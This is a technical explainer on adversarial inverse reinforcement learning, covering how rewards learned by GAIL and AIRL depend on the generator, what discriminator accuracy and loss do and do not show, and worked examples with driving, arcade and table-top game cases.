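# Evaluating rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning when the generator varies

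## How a reward is learned against a generator, and what may be claimed for it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from recordings of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number for each thing the agent might do, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the reward down is often the hard part. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A designer could reward the driver for bringing her speed closer to that of the traffic, but would also have to set rewards for the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and balance them all by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that balance from existing recordings of real drivers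 merging.

One popular version of inverse reinforcement learning trains two models together. The generator is a policy that produces behaviour. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to distinguish the generator's behaviour from that of the recorded agent, and the reward comes from this classifier. The reward therefore depends on the generator, and a researcher who uses a different generator may get a different reward from the same recordings. This makes it hard to know what a learned reward is evidence of.

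### The decision problem and its inverse

A state is the situation at one moment, which in the motorway merge means the positions and speeds of the merging car and the cars around it. The driver picks an action, such as braking or accelerating gently. The dynamics give the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and they include how the other drivers behave as well as the physics of the car. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its original value.

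A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes a whole driving habit. A single drive from the slip road into the lane is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. To find a policy's visitation distribution, we count how often each state-action pair occurs per drive, averaged over many drives, discount later occurrences in the same way, and scale the counts to sum to 1. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call the unscaled counts the occupancy measure. The expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of the unscaled count times the reward. Two policies with the same visitation distribution therefore earn the same expected return whatever the reward is, so a program can copy an agent perfectly without anyone finding out what the agent wanted.

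In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown. The agent in the recordings is the expert, its recorded trajectories are the demonstrations, and the objective it pursues is the true reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, describes the task as recovering a reward for which the expert's policy is near-optimal. Far too many rewards meet this condition. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Arora and Doshi list this among the field's basic difficulties.

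The usual remedy is an assumption about how reward turns into conduct, or a behaviour model. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model, which they take from earlier work by Brian Ziebart:

probability of a trajectory ∝ (probability of its start and transitions under the dynamics) × exp(return)

If two drives are equally feasible, the model makes one about 2.7 times as likely as the other if it earns one more unit of return, and about 7.4 times as likely if it earns two more. The expert therefore usually takes good drives but may occasionally take a poor one. The all-zero reward is now a poor explanation of good driving, because it predicts a driver who acts at random. The learned reward is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, and that probability is the reward's fit. The model determines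 which behaviour follows from a given reward, but Fu and colleagues state explicitly that many rewards can still produce the same behaviour.

### The adversarial loop

Computing the fit exactly requires comparing each demonstration with every other trajectory that the dynamics allow, and outside toy problems nobody can list them all. Improving the fit gradually only requires raising the reward on the steps the expert took and lowering it on the steps the current reward predicts. The demonstrations supply the expert's steps. For the predicted steps, Fu and colleagues train a policy, called the generator, to produce trajectories that contain them.

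Their algorithm starts from the demonstrations, an initial policy and an initial discriminator, and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the generator in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression on expert and generator samples, so that it outputs D, the probability that a sample came from the expert.
3. Set the reward of each sample to its log-odds, log D − log(1 − D).
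4. Update the generator, with any reinforcement-learning method, so that it earns more of this reward.

Suppose the experts on the slip road leave a generous gap and the generator, early on, cuts in close. The discriminator soon gives a low D to cutting in, the reward there turns negative, and the next version of the generator leaves a gap too. Gap size then no longer separates expert driving from generated driving, so the discriminator has to rely on some other difference, perhaps how late the driver brakes. Ideally, training ends with no difference left and D equal to one half everywhere.

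Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, run the same kind of loop with a language model as the generator. The prompt serves as the state, and the whole reply is one action. Their discriminator uses eight measured features of the reply, including its length and a helpfulness score. They keep refitting it because a discriminator fitted against only the initial model's replies can go on rewarding cues that no longer distinguish current replies from demonstrations. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) makes the more general point that as a policy improves, its outputs can drift away from the examples used to train a fixed reward model.

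Researchers do not all turn D into a reward in the same way. Ho and Ermon's choice amounts to −log(1 − D), although their own D is the probability that a sample is *not* the expert's, a reversal of notation that Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, point out. Wiliński and colleagues use log D. All three formulas rise with D, so they rank single steps identically, but their signs differ:

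| D | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.30 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.11 | −2.30 |

The reward's sign matters whenever the policy's actions affect how long an episode lasts. An always-positive reward encourages the policy to prolong the episode, and an always-negative one to end it early.

The loop produces a trained generator and a trained discriminator, and the two best-known methods differ in what they return. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), developed by Ho and Ermon, returns the policy. They treat the discriminator as a local cost function that guides the policy during training. If training reaches its ideal end, D is one half for every state and action, and no preferences can be extracted from the discriminator. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore does not fully count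 GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), developed by Fu and colleagues, returns a reward along with the policy. It includes the generator's action probabilities in the discriminator's formula, so that a separate learned function remains informative even when D is one half. Fu and colleagues prove that, under restrictive conditions, this function can recover the true reward up to a constant.

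In practice, training usually stops before the ideal end point, and people then use a discriminator's score directly as a reward, as Wiliński and colleagues do.

### What can vary in the generator

The discriminator learns what counts as "not expert" entirely from the generator's samples. The generator configuration is everything that determines those samples: the model and its starting weights, the training algorithm, the entropy or KL penalty, the training budget, the reuse of old samples, and the sampling temperature. Papers often put several of these in an appendix.

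The generator's starting weights differ between papers. Ho and Ermon began from random networks, and suggested that behavioural cloning, which is supervised copying of the expert's actions, might give a faster start. Wiliński and colleagues begin either from an instruction-tuned model or from a copy fine-tuned on the demonstrations. These two starting points give the classifier very different tasks, since fine-tuning has already removed many of the differences between the generator's output and the demonstrations. The training algorithm also varies. Fu and colleagues update the generator with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy, while Orsini and colleagues built one implementation with four interchangeable algorithms and more than 50 adjustable choices, some for the generator and some for the discriminator.

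Penalties control how strongly the generator optimizes the reward. An entropy bonus favors random actions, and Fu and colleagues weighted it ten times as heavily in a small maze as on their simulated walking and swimming robots. Language-model work more often uses a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a fixed reference model. The budget covers the number of rounds and the number of samples in each. Temperature sets how randomly a language model's words are drawn. Orsini and colleagues mention a similar practice in robotics, where the policy's noise is switched off during evaluation, so the evaluated policy differs slightly from the one that produced the training samples. The discount is a borderline case because it formally belongs to the task, but Orsini and colleagues tune it like any other training setting.

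The easiest item to overlook is the reuse of old samples, which means the discriminator is not trained against the current generator alone. Fu and colleagues mix in samples from the previous 20 rounds. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, draw from a buffer of past experience, so their discriminator is trained against a mixture of all the policies that have appeared during training. Wiliński and colleagues give half of the total weight to the initial data and half to recent replies with matching demonstrations. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warms up the discriminator on the starting model's outputs. It also labels outputs as expert when their final answer agrees with the expert's, so the discriminator learns partly to separate right answers from wrong ones. According to *Learning to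 Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, the method of *Escaping the Verifier* uses a single model as both generator and discriminator, so changing the generator also changes the discriminator.

### Three claims about a learned reward

When somebody reports that inverse reinforcement learning has "recovered" a reward, they may mean any of three things.

- The reward works: policies do well at the task when someone trains them with it, or selects them with it from a set of candidates.
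- The reward explains the data: the demonstrations are probable under it, given a behaviour model.
- The reward matches the true reward. This cannot mean equality number by number, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies by return as it was. It means agreement up to changes that make no difference to the expert's preferences.

Kostrikov and colleagues describe how a reward can work without matching the agent's behavior to the expert's. When a simulated robot has to walk and the episode ends if it falls, the reward −log(1 − D) is positive at every step, however the discriminator classifies it, and the robot receives nothing more once the episode ends. The robot therefore collects the most reward by staying on its feet. A constant reward of 1 per step would also encourage it to stay up, though it contains no information about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude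 that in such cases the policy's success can hardly be credited to the learned reward, because the training algorithm can often solve the task with any strictly positive reward. The same formula can fail badly where the expert finishes as fast as possible, since the agent may collect more reward by circling near the expert's path than by reaching the goal.

A learned reward can explain the demonstrations without matching the true reward, as Fu and colleagues show with a three-state world. From S the agent can go to A or to B, and from either it returns to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the expert goes back and forth between S and A. A second reward gives +1 for choosing the action that leads to A, −1 for the action that leads to B, and nothing for returning. Without discounting, each round trip has the same total reward in both cases, so demonstrations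 made of whole round trips are equally probable under either reward, and no number of them can distinguish the two. If the world then changes so that the action that used to lead to A leads to B, the second reward still gives +1 for that action. An agent trained on it will repeatedly visit B and get −1 under the true reward each time it returns to S.

*PAGAR* (2023) also states, in general terms, that several rewards can be consistent with the demonstrations even when the demonstrations are infinite. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) distinguishes "data alignment" from "task alignment". Task alignment is closer to working than to matching, because *PAGAR* describes a misaligned reward as one whose optimal policy fails to accomplish the task.

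Matching the true reward also does not guarantee that a learned reward works well for training. Fu and colleagues note that a true reward may be so sparse, giving nothing until the goal is reached, that a training algorithm makes little progress with it, whereas a reward with well-placed hints along the way can speed up learning.

The claim someone needs to make about a reward depends on what they want to use it for. Arora and Doshi give reuse as a main attraction of learning a reward, since a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward may carry over. In their best-known example, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and then trained a controller on the result. A reward reused this way has to work for the new policy, and the generator's success during reward learning does not show that it will. The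 kind of reuse also matters, because a reward that succeeds at one use may not succeed at another. Wiliński and colleagues, for example, use their reward both to pick the best of several finished replies and to train the model further.

Learned rewards can also be used for prediction, and Arora and Doshi mention forecasts of taxi routes and pedestrians' movements. If conditions don't change, a reward that explains past behaviour may be enough for forecasting, whether or not it is what the taxi drivers care about. If a road closes, the reward must also predict how drivers respond to the change. In the three-state world, both rewards predict the expert equally well until the rewiring, but afterwards one of them predicts the opposite of what the expert would do.

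The most demanding use of a learned reward is to infer an agent's goals. Arora and Doshi trace this use to an early hope of building computational models of human and animal behaviour. It requires the learned reward to match the agent's true reward, which researchers can check directly only in synthetic tests, where they wrote the true reward themselves. A reward over a few named features, such as that of Wiliński and colleagues, is easier to inspect, and inspection can expose a shortcut such as rewarding length alone. Researchers still need separate evidence that the expert has the same objective.

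## What discriminator accuracy measures

Discriminator accuracy is the share of samples, half from the expert and half from the generator, that the discriminator assigns to the right source. It is the easiest number to get from an adversarial run. In the open-source library imitation, every discriminator update uses equal numbers of expert and generator samples and returns the loss and the accuracy, according to the documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*. Users therefore get an accuracy curve without extra work, but it is hard to tell what a good curve looks like, because high accuracy means that the discriminator separates the two sources well, while accuracy near 50%, the rate of random guessing, may mean that the generator imitates the expert well.

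### The best achievable accuracy

Suppose we know exactly how often each source produces each sample x, and write p(x) for the expert's probability and q(x) for the generator's. Someone who sees x in a balanced set should guess whichever source produces it more often. The accuracy of this rule is

best accuracy = ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x))

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them, so max(p, q) = (p + q)/2 + |p − q|/2. Because p and q each sum to 1, the averages contribute exactly ½ to the accuracy. The distances contribute half of the total variation (TV), which is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. So

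best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

Suppose the expert on the slip road leaves a narrow gap in 10% of merges, a medium gap in 30% and a wide gap in 60%, while the generator leaves them in 40%, 40% and 20%. The differences are 30, 10 and 40 percentage points, so TV is half their sum, 0.4, and the best possible accuracy is 70%. A discriminator achieves this accuracy by guessing "expert" for wide gaps and "generator" for the rest.

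This formula does not contain the true reward. The expert might leave wide gaps because she fears a crash, because she wants to save fuel, or because her employer monitors her driving. As long as she drives the same way, p stays the same, and so does the best accuracy against any given generator. The log-odds of an ideal discriminator have no term for the true reward either. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives them as the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visitation frequency to the policy's.

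Accuracy also leaves out most of what a learned reward contains. It depends only on whether D is above or below one half, whereas a policy in training responds to the size of the reward. Two discriminators can place the same samples above one half, and so have the same accuracy, but rank the samples on each side in opposite orders. The formula that converts D into a reward also affects training, but it doesn't change the accuracy of a given discriminator. Chirra and colleagues kept the discriminator's settings fixed and searched for a better formula on a small version of Space Invaders. Compared with GAIL's formula, the best one they found brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's and raised its normalised return by 12.5%.

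The formula does let us bound the difference between the expert's and the generator's expected returns under the true reward. If the reward for a single step always lies between 0 and 1, the returns differ by at most TV/(1 − γ), where TV is the total variation distance between their visitation distributions. With γ = 0.99 and a best achievable accuracy of 55%, TV is 0.1, so the generator's return is within 10 points of the expert's on a scale from 0 to 100. This bound holds for every reward in that range, so it doesn't help identify the expert's reward. It also requires the best achievable accuracy, which a particular discriminator may fall well short of.

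### Loss, sampling error and held-out samples

Most implementations train the discriminator with a loss of −ln D for an expert sample and −ln(1 − D) for a generator sample. A discriminator that always outputs one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, per sample. Adversarial imitation took its discriminator from image-generating models called generative adversarial nets (GANs). *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) notes that always outputting one half is the best strategy for a GAN's discriminator when the real and generated distributions are the same.

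A discriminator's loss can be near 0.693 even when its accuracy is far from 50%. If it outputs 0.51 for every expert sample and 0.49 for every generator sample, it classifies every sample correctly, but its loss is still 0.673. A discriminator that is right 60% of the time but has 95% confidence in every prediction has a loss of about 1.23, higher than the 0.693 it would get by always outputting 0.5.

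Accuracy figures also have sampling error. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a classifier's accuracy to test whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. If they do, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and accuracy on n test samples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 400 samples that is 2.5 percentage points, so 53% is well within chance variation and 55% is two standard deviations above 50%. By their approximation, if the classifier's long-run accuracy is 55%, a test at the usual 5% level has about a 64% chance of detecting the difference with 400 samples and about a 94% chance with 1,000. The calculation assumes independent samples, but successive moments of one drive are very similar. Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstration trajectories per task, so the uncertainty in a setup like theirs may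 be much larger than the number of state-action pairs suggests.

Discriminator accuracy also depends on which generator samples are included. By default, the imitation library trains the discriminator on only the generator's most recent batch. A discriminator trained on a buffer of samples from all past policies, as in the work of Kostrikov and colleagues, can stay highly accurate even after the current generator's samples have become hard to distinguish from the expert's, because the buffer still contains easy samples from early rounds.

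The expert half of each batch comes from the same demonstrations in every round, and a large enough discriminator can memorise them. Its training accuracy then stays high even against a generator that drives exactly like the expert. To estimate the gap between the two sources, researchers need held-out accuracy, which they measure on demonstrations kept out of training and on fresh generator samples. Apart from sampling error, the limit of 1/2 + TV/2 applies to held-out accuracy but not to training accuracy.

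Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tested for such memorisation in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. They trained AIRL on eight trajectories from a synthetic expert in each of two games, Catcher (where a paddle catches falling blocks) and Enduro (an Atari racing game). They then gave the discriminator new trajectories from the same expert and counted how often it attributed them to the generator. They treated 50% as ideal and anything higher as a sign of overfitting. Training on more samples sharply reduced the overfitting but did not remove it.

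An accuracy of 50% is ideal only if the generator matches the expert. In Enduro, the learned policies scored far below the expert's 400-plus points, so a discriminator that had not overfitted should have recognised new expert trajectories more than half the time. The test may understate overfitting in Enduro as a result.

Less overfitting was not reliably associated with better play, either. In Enduro, a discriminator trained on 1,024 frames in a compressed encoding made fewer of these errors than one trained on more than 16,000 raw frames, but the amount of data affected the policy's score more than the encoding did.

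### Accuracy near 100%

Held-out accuracy near 100% means that expert and generator samples hardly overlap, often because the generator is weak. A newly initialised driving policy, for example, weaves across the lanes, so almost any classifier can spot it. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) call the result discriminator saturation in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, a survey of work in robotics and animation. The discriminator classifies everything correctly early in training, and the policy gets no informative reward. If the reward is −log(1 − D), for instance, samples with a D of 0.001 and 0.0001 both get a reward close to zero, so weaving a little less barely raises the driving policy's reward.

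The discriminator may also have found a feature that separates the two sets of samples but has little to do with the task. Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this problem with images. They trained generators of various sizes on photographs of bedrooms and faces, for 1 to 200 passes through the data, and then tested how well new classifiers could separate generated images from real ones. On raw pixels, the classifiers were almost perfect against every generator, however good its images looked, because all the generators left checkerboard-like patterns. The scores became more useful for choosing between generators only after Lopez-Paz and Oquab passed the images through a network pre-trained on natural photographs and classified its outputs instead.

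Demonstrations of behaviour also have features that reveal their source. Orsini and colleagues used recordings of people opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. The people stopped when they considered the task done, whereas the agent's episodes always lasted exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this may make it impossible for the agent to match the demonstrations exactly. In language-model work, people's answers may be shorter than the model's or differ in style, and a discriminator can use these differences to separate the two whether or not the answers are right.

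If the expert always does one harmless thing that the generator never does, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1 and the best possible discriminator accuracy is 100%, even if the two behave identically in every respect that the expert cares about. A reward taken from such a discriminator may then be given mostly for doing the harmless thing.

### Accuracy near 50%

If the two distributions match, no classifier can do better than 50% on held-out samples. Successful imitation therefore gives an accuracy of about 50%, but several kinds of failure do too.

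The generator may differ from the expert only in rare cases. Suppose it drives exactly like the expert except that it hits another car in 2% of merges. The TV between their merges is 0.02, so even the best possible discriminator reaches only 51% accuracy. With 400 samples, that is well within sampling error of the 50% expected by chance. Most people would still rate the two drivers very differently.

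The discriminator may be too small to detect the difference between the generator's distribution and the target. Arora and colleagues prove this for a generator that has memorised m examples from the target distribution and returns one of them at random. If the target is a bell curve in many dimensions, new samples from it practically never match a memorised example, so the two distributions are as far apart as they can be, and an unlimited discriminator would reach 100% accuracy. But the average output of a network with p parameters differs by at most ε between the two distributions once m is larger than p/ε², up to constants and logarithmic factors. This is because a network of limited size can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different functions, and a large enough set of examples gives nearly the right average for all of them. More training data for the discriminator doesn't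 help, since its size is the constraint.

The theorem shows that a fooled discriminator does not, in general, imply a match. It does not show that any particular generator has memorised its data, and because its constant is unspecified, it can't be used to establish that a particular network is large enough. Li and colleagues describe a related failure in practice, called mode collapse, where the policy settles on a narrow set of movements that reliably fool the discriminator. Suppose half of the expert's merges are ahead of the nearest lorry and half behind it, and the generator always merges ahead. TV is then 0.5, and a perfect discriminator reaches 75% accuracy, but a weaker one may stay close to 50%.

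The discriminator's inputs may also omit the difference. If it receives one state and action at a time, it can miss a driver who alternates between braking and accelerating every half second, if the expert uses both actions equally often in the same states. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator receives only eight summary features of a reply, so it cannot detect a mistake that leaves all eight unchanged.

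Researchers also weaken the discriminator on purpose, because a policy can have trouble learning from one that is too accurate. In 2021, Orsini and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, called regularisers, in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, did best overall, and the standard methods of dropout and weight decay came close. Regularisers made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks. Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results, and those without internal regularisation did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The best settings for human demonstrations used smaller networks and more regularisation than those for synthetic ones, perhaps because people's quirks are easier to overfit.

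Orsini and colleagues measured the policies' returns, not the discriminators' accuracy, so their study gives no target accuracy. The right amount of regularisation also seems to depend on the task. Chirra and colleagues tested regulariser settings from that study on three small arcade games, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's. GAIL averaged 0.85 without a regulariser and 0.32 with spectral normalisation.

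### Near-chance accuracy in a table-top game

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, report a run in which the discriminator's accuracy looked healthy but the policy played badly. In Klask, a table-top game, two players steer magnetic pegs from under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. KlaskTron is a robotic version with a simulator, and Sohm and colleagues trained GAIL in the simulator for about 5 million steps. Each input to the discriminator covered a single moment and contained the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs, plus the velocity commands. To stop the discriminator from becoming too strong, they froze it whenever its accuracy on generated samples passed 75%.

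The policy drifted to the centre of the board and played passively, even though training was stable and the loss of about 0.68 and discriminator accuracy of 55–60% could suggest that the generator had nearly caught up with the expert. In self-play its goals ratio was 1.14, against 1.05 for behavioural cloning, and it steered its peg into its own goal in 20% of episodes, against 16%. It did better in direct play against the cloned policy, with a ratio of 1.36, so its play was poor by the standards of the game but not worse than cloning.

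The low accuracy looks odd given the velocity commands. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the generator's were at exactly 1.0, the maximum, on 99.65% of steps. If the discriminator received both on the same scale, and the accuracy figure comes from the same stage of training, a threshold on command size would classify more than 99% of samples correctly. The two distributions would then be almost completely separate, and an accuracy of 55–60% would be far below what was achievable, perhaps because of the freezing. Sohm and colleagues list the difference in command size as a confound and do not claim to know why the policy failed.

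To test what the discriminator had learned, they also took expert samples and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The log-odds fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), so the discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball. But the log-odds ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, or a D between 0.50 and 0.52. Because D never dropped below one half, the discriminator would label a typical sample "expert" at any distance, and its accuracy on these samples would be the same if it had never learned the cue.

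The expert's training reward included a term for closeness to the ball, and Sohm and colleagues take the probe as support for that term. The probe seems to me weak evidence about the reward in general, since a player who cares only about goals also has to get near the ball. The results also come from a single trained GAIL policy.

### Faults that accuracy can expose

Accuracy is still worth plotting, because many faults in the training loop affect it. If it starts near 100% and stays there, the discriminator has probably saturated. Researchers can update it less often or regularise it. Li and colleagues also mention losses based on the Wasserstein distance, which are meant to keep the reward informative when the discriminator is strong. Accuracy near 50% in the first rounds, while the generator still acts at random, suggests a fault in the discriminator itself, such as mixed-up labels, missing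 inputs or a learning rate that is far too low. If training accuracy is high but held-out accuracy is near 50%, the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations. A sudden rise late in training may mean that a policy update went wrong, or that the discriminator has found a new way to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking for a give-away in the samples that the classifier labels most confidently and the features it relies on most. When they trained a classifier to separate positive from negative facial expressions, its weights showed that it relied on the eyebrows, smile lines and lips, as one would hope. A similar inspection could reveal whether a discriminator for written answers relied mainly on length.

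For a finished generator, they recommend training a new discriminator on held-out data, because the one from the training loop may have overfitted to artefacts of its own generator. If new discriminators reach 100% accuracy on several generators, the area under each discriminator's training curve can still separate the generators, since it reflects how quickly the discriminator learns to tell samples from real data. They also suggest measuring how accurately a discriminator tells the generator's samples from the training data and, separately, from held-out data. The two accuracies should be similar, and a generator whose samples are much harder to distinguish from the training data than from held-out data has probably copied the training data.

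## Why the learned reward changes with the generator

A reward taken from a discriminator describes how the expert differs from a particular generator. The discriminator's loss function shows exactly how the reward depends on that generator.

### The log-odds of an ideal discriminator

Take one state-action pair x. The expert produces it with frequency p(x) and the generator with frequency q(x). In a balanced set, x contributes the following to the discriminator's loss, apart from a factor of one half:

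−p(x) ln D(x) − q(x) ln(1 − D(x))

An ideal discriminator can choose D separately for every x. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when p/D = q/(1 − D). Solving for D gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

log-odds = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

Chirra and colleagues prove the same result in an appendix. Log-odds of zero mean that the expert and the generator visit x equally often. The expert visits x twice as often as the generator when the log-odds are 0.69, and half as often when they are −0.69.

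A reward made from these log-odds therefore corrects one particular generator. A high value means that the generator has so far done x less often than the expert, whether or not x is a good thing to do. When Chirra and colleagues estimated the log-odds of the pairs their policies visited in the small Space Invaders game, most values lay between −1 and 0, so the policies visited those pairs up to 2.7 times as often as the expert. A long tail reached about −2, which they associate with nearly random play.

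The formula assumes equal numbers of expert and generator samples. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) gives the general version, which adds the logarithm of the ratio of expert to generator samples. With twice as many generator samples as expert samples, all the log-odds fall by 0.69. The ranking of single steps stays the same, but some rewards may change sign.

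### One expert and four generators

Suppose one state has three actions, A, B and C, and the expert picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expert is noisily optimal, as in the maximum-entropy model, so each probability is proportional to the exponential of the action's true reward. If we set the true reward of A to 0, the reward of B is ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ −1.25 and the reward of C is ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ −1.95. The expert sometimes picks C, its worst option, because its choices are noisy.

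We train an ideal discriminator against each of four generators and use its log-odds as the reward. Each discriminator's accuracy is the best achievable, 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions it distinguishes.

| Generator | Probabilities of A, B, C | Best accuracy | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 68% | 0.74 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
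| B-heavy | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 55% | 0.15 | −0.41 | 0 |
| C-light | 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 55% | −0.13 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| Expert copy | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform generator gives the best reward even though it is the worst imitator, because its ln q is the same for every action and the log-odds therefore equal the true reward plus a constant of 0.74. The expert copy imitates perfectly, but the reward learned with it contains no information.

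The B-heavy and C-light generators have the same best accuracy, but the rewards learned against them rank the actions differently. The order is A, C, B against the B-heavy generator and C, B, A against the C-light generator, which is the exact reverse of the true order. The C-light generator picks C a tenth as often as the expert does, so the discriminator correctly gives C a reward of ln 10 = 2.30.

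The C-light generator earns more true reward than the expert (−0.26 per choice, compared with −0.45) because it makes fewer noisy choices. Correcting it towards the expert therefore lowers its true reward. That is fine if the aim is to imitate the expert, but it shows that a correction can be very different from an objective.

The formula that turns log-odds into a reward can also change the ranking. FAIRL, one of the methods that Chirra and colleagues compare, uses −ℓ·exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the log-odds. With the C-light generator, this formula gives A a reward of 0.12, B −0.05 and C −23, so A now ranks first and C last, even though the discriminator is the same. They describe FAIRL as rewarding a policy for slightly exceeding the expert's visitation, so that it spreads out and covers the expert's behaviour from outside. FAIRL did poorly in both of their groups of test tasks, and they suspect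 that the unbounded penalties are the cause.

### Using the reward without its generator

It may seem odd that a reward with the actions in reverse order can train a good imitator. It can, if the new policy starts from the generator that the reward corrects. Take the C-light generator's probabilities, multiply each by exp(reward), and rescale them to sum to 1. Since exp(reward) is p/q, the old generator's q cancels and leaves p:

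0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70, 0.19 × 1.053 = 0.20, 0.01 × 10 = 0.10

The result is exactly the expert policy. The same policy maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, with weight 1, for moving away from the old generator.

Suppose instead that somebody saves the reward, discards the generator, and trains a new policy with an ordinary entropy bonus of weight 1. The best policy then picks each option with probability proportional to exp(reward) alone. It picks A 7% of the time, B 9% and C 84%. Under the true reward it earns −1.74, while a policy that picks at random earns −1.07. Without the entropy bonus, the new policy would always pick C and earn −1.95, the worst possible result.

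Even inside the training loop, the generator can overshoot the expert if the discriminator isn't refitted between updates. Applying the C-light reward once gives the expert policy, but applying it again without refitting the discriminator gives a policy that picks C 55% of the time. Arenz and Neumann warn that because the reward is specific to the current policy, it can quickly become invalid if the policy update is too greedy. Their method adds a penalty for diverging from the previous policy, so the objective explicitly includes the old generator. They prove that with this penalty, even large updates bring the policy closer to the expert, as long as the discriminator is optimal.

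### What AIRL's discriminator repairs

Another way to deal with the old generator is to put its action probabilities into the discriminator. AIRL does this with the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the generator's known probability of action a in state s, and f is the function that the discriminator learns. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out why this is practical. The primer notes that in most adversarial training it is easy to sample from the generator but expensive to compute how likely a given sample was, whereas a policy gives its action probabilities directly.

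The log-odds of this discriminator are f − ln π(a|s). In the one-state example, the ideal log-odds are ln p − ln π, so f must equal ln p. This gives −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 for A, B and C with all four generators, including the expert copy. These values are the true rewards minus 0.36. With a single state and an ideal discriminator, AIRL's form makes the learned reward independent of the generator.

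With more than one state, p and q are visitation frequencies, and each is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action in it. The log-odds then have two parts:

log-odds = ln(expert's action probability / generator's action probability) + ln(expert's state frequency / generator's state frequency)

*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) makes the same split. It treats the discriminator as combining a question about states (how likely is this state under the expert rather than the policy?) with a question about behaviour in them. AIRL's form includes only the generator's action probability, so its ideal f is

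f(s, a) = ln π_E(a|s) + ln(expert's state frequency / generator's state frequency)

where π_E is the expert's policy. The generator's action probabilities cancel, but its state frequencies do not.

Suppose the expert is close behind a lorry 5% of the time, the generator is there 20% of the time, and both brake in that state 90% of the time. Their braking rates match, but f for braking is ln 0.9 + ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.49. If the generator is there only 2.5% of the time, f for the same action in the same state is 0.59. The second term doesn't change which action has the highest f within a state, but it does change which states are worth reaching. During training, it usefully discourages the generator from getting too close to lorries. A new policy trained on the saved f would be discouraged in the same way, even if it had never had that problem.

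*Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) handles the two parts separately by training one discriminator to estimate the ratio of state frequencies and a second that uses this estimate, so one can at least inspect the state term.

The state term disappears once the generator visits each state as often as the expert does. If the generator matches the expert fully, D is one half everywhere and f = ln π_E(a|s), as Fu and colleagues show. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is the expert's advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the state's overall value, counting the action's later consequences. The advantage differs from the reward for a single step, and separating the two requires further assumptions.

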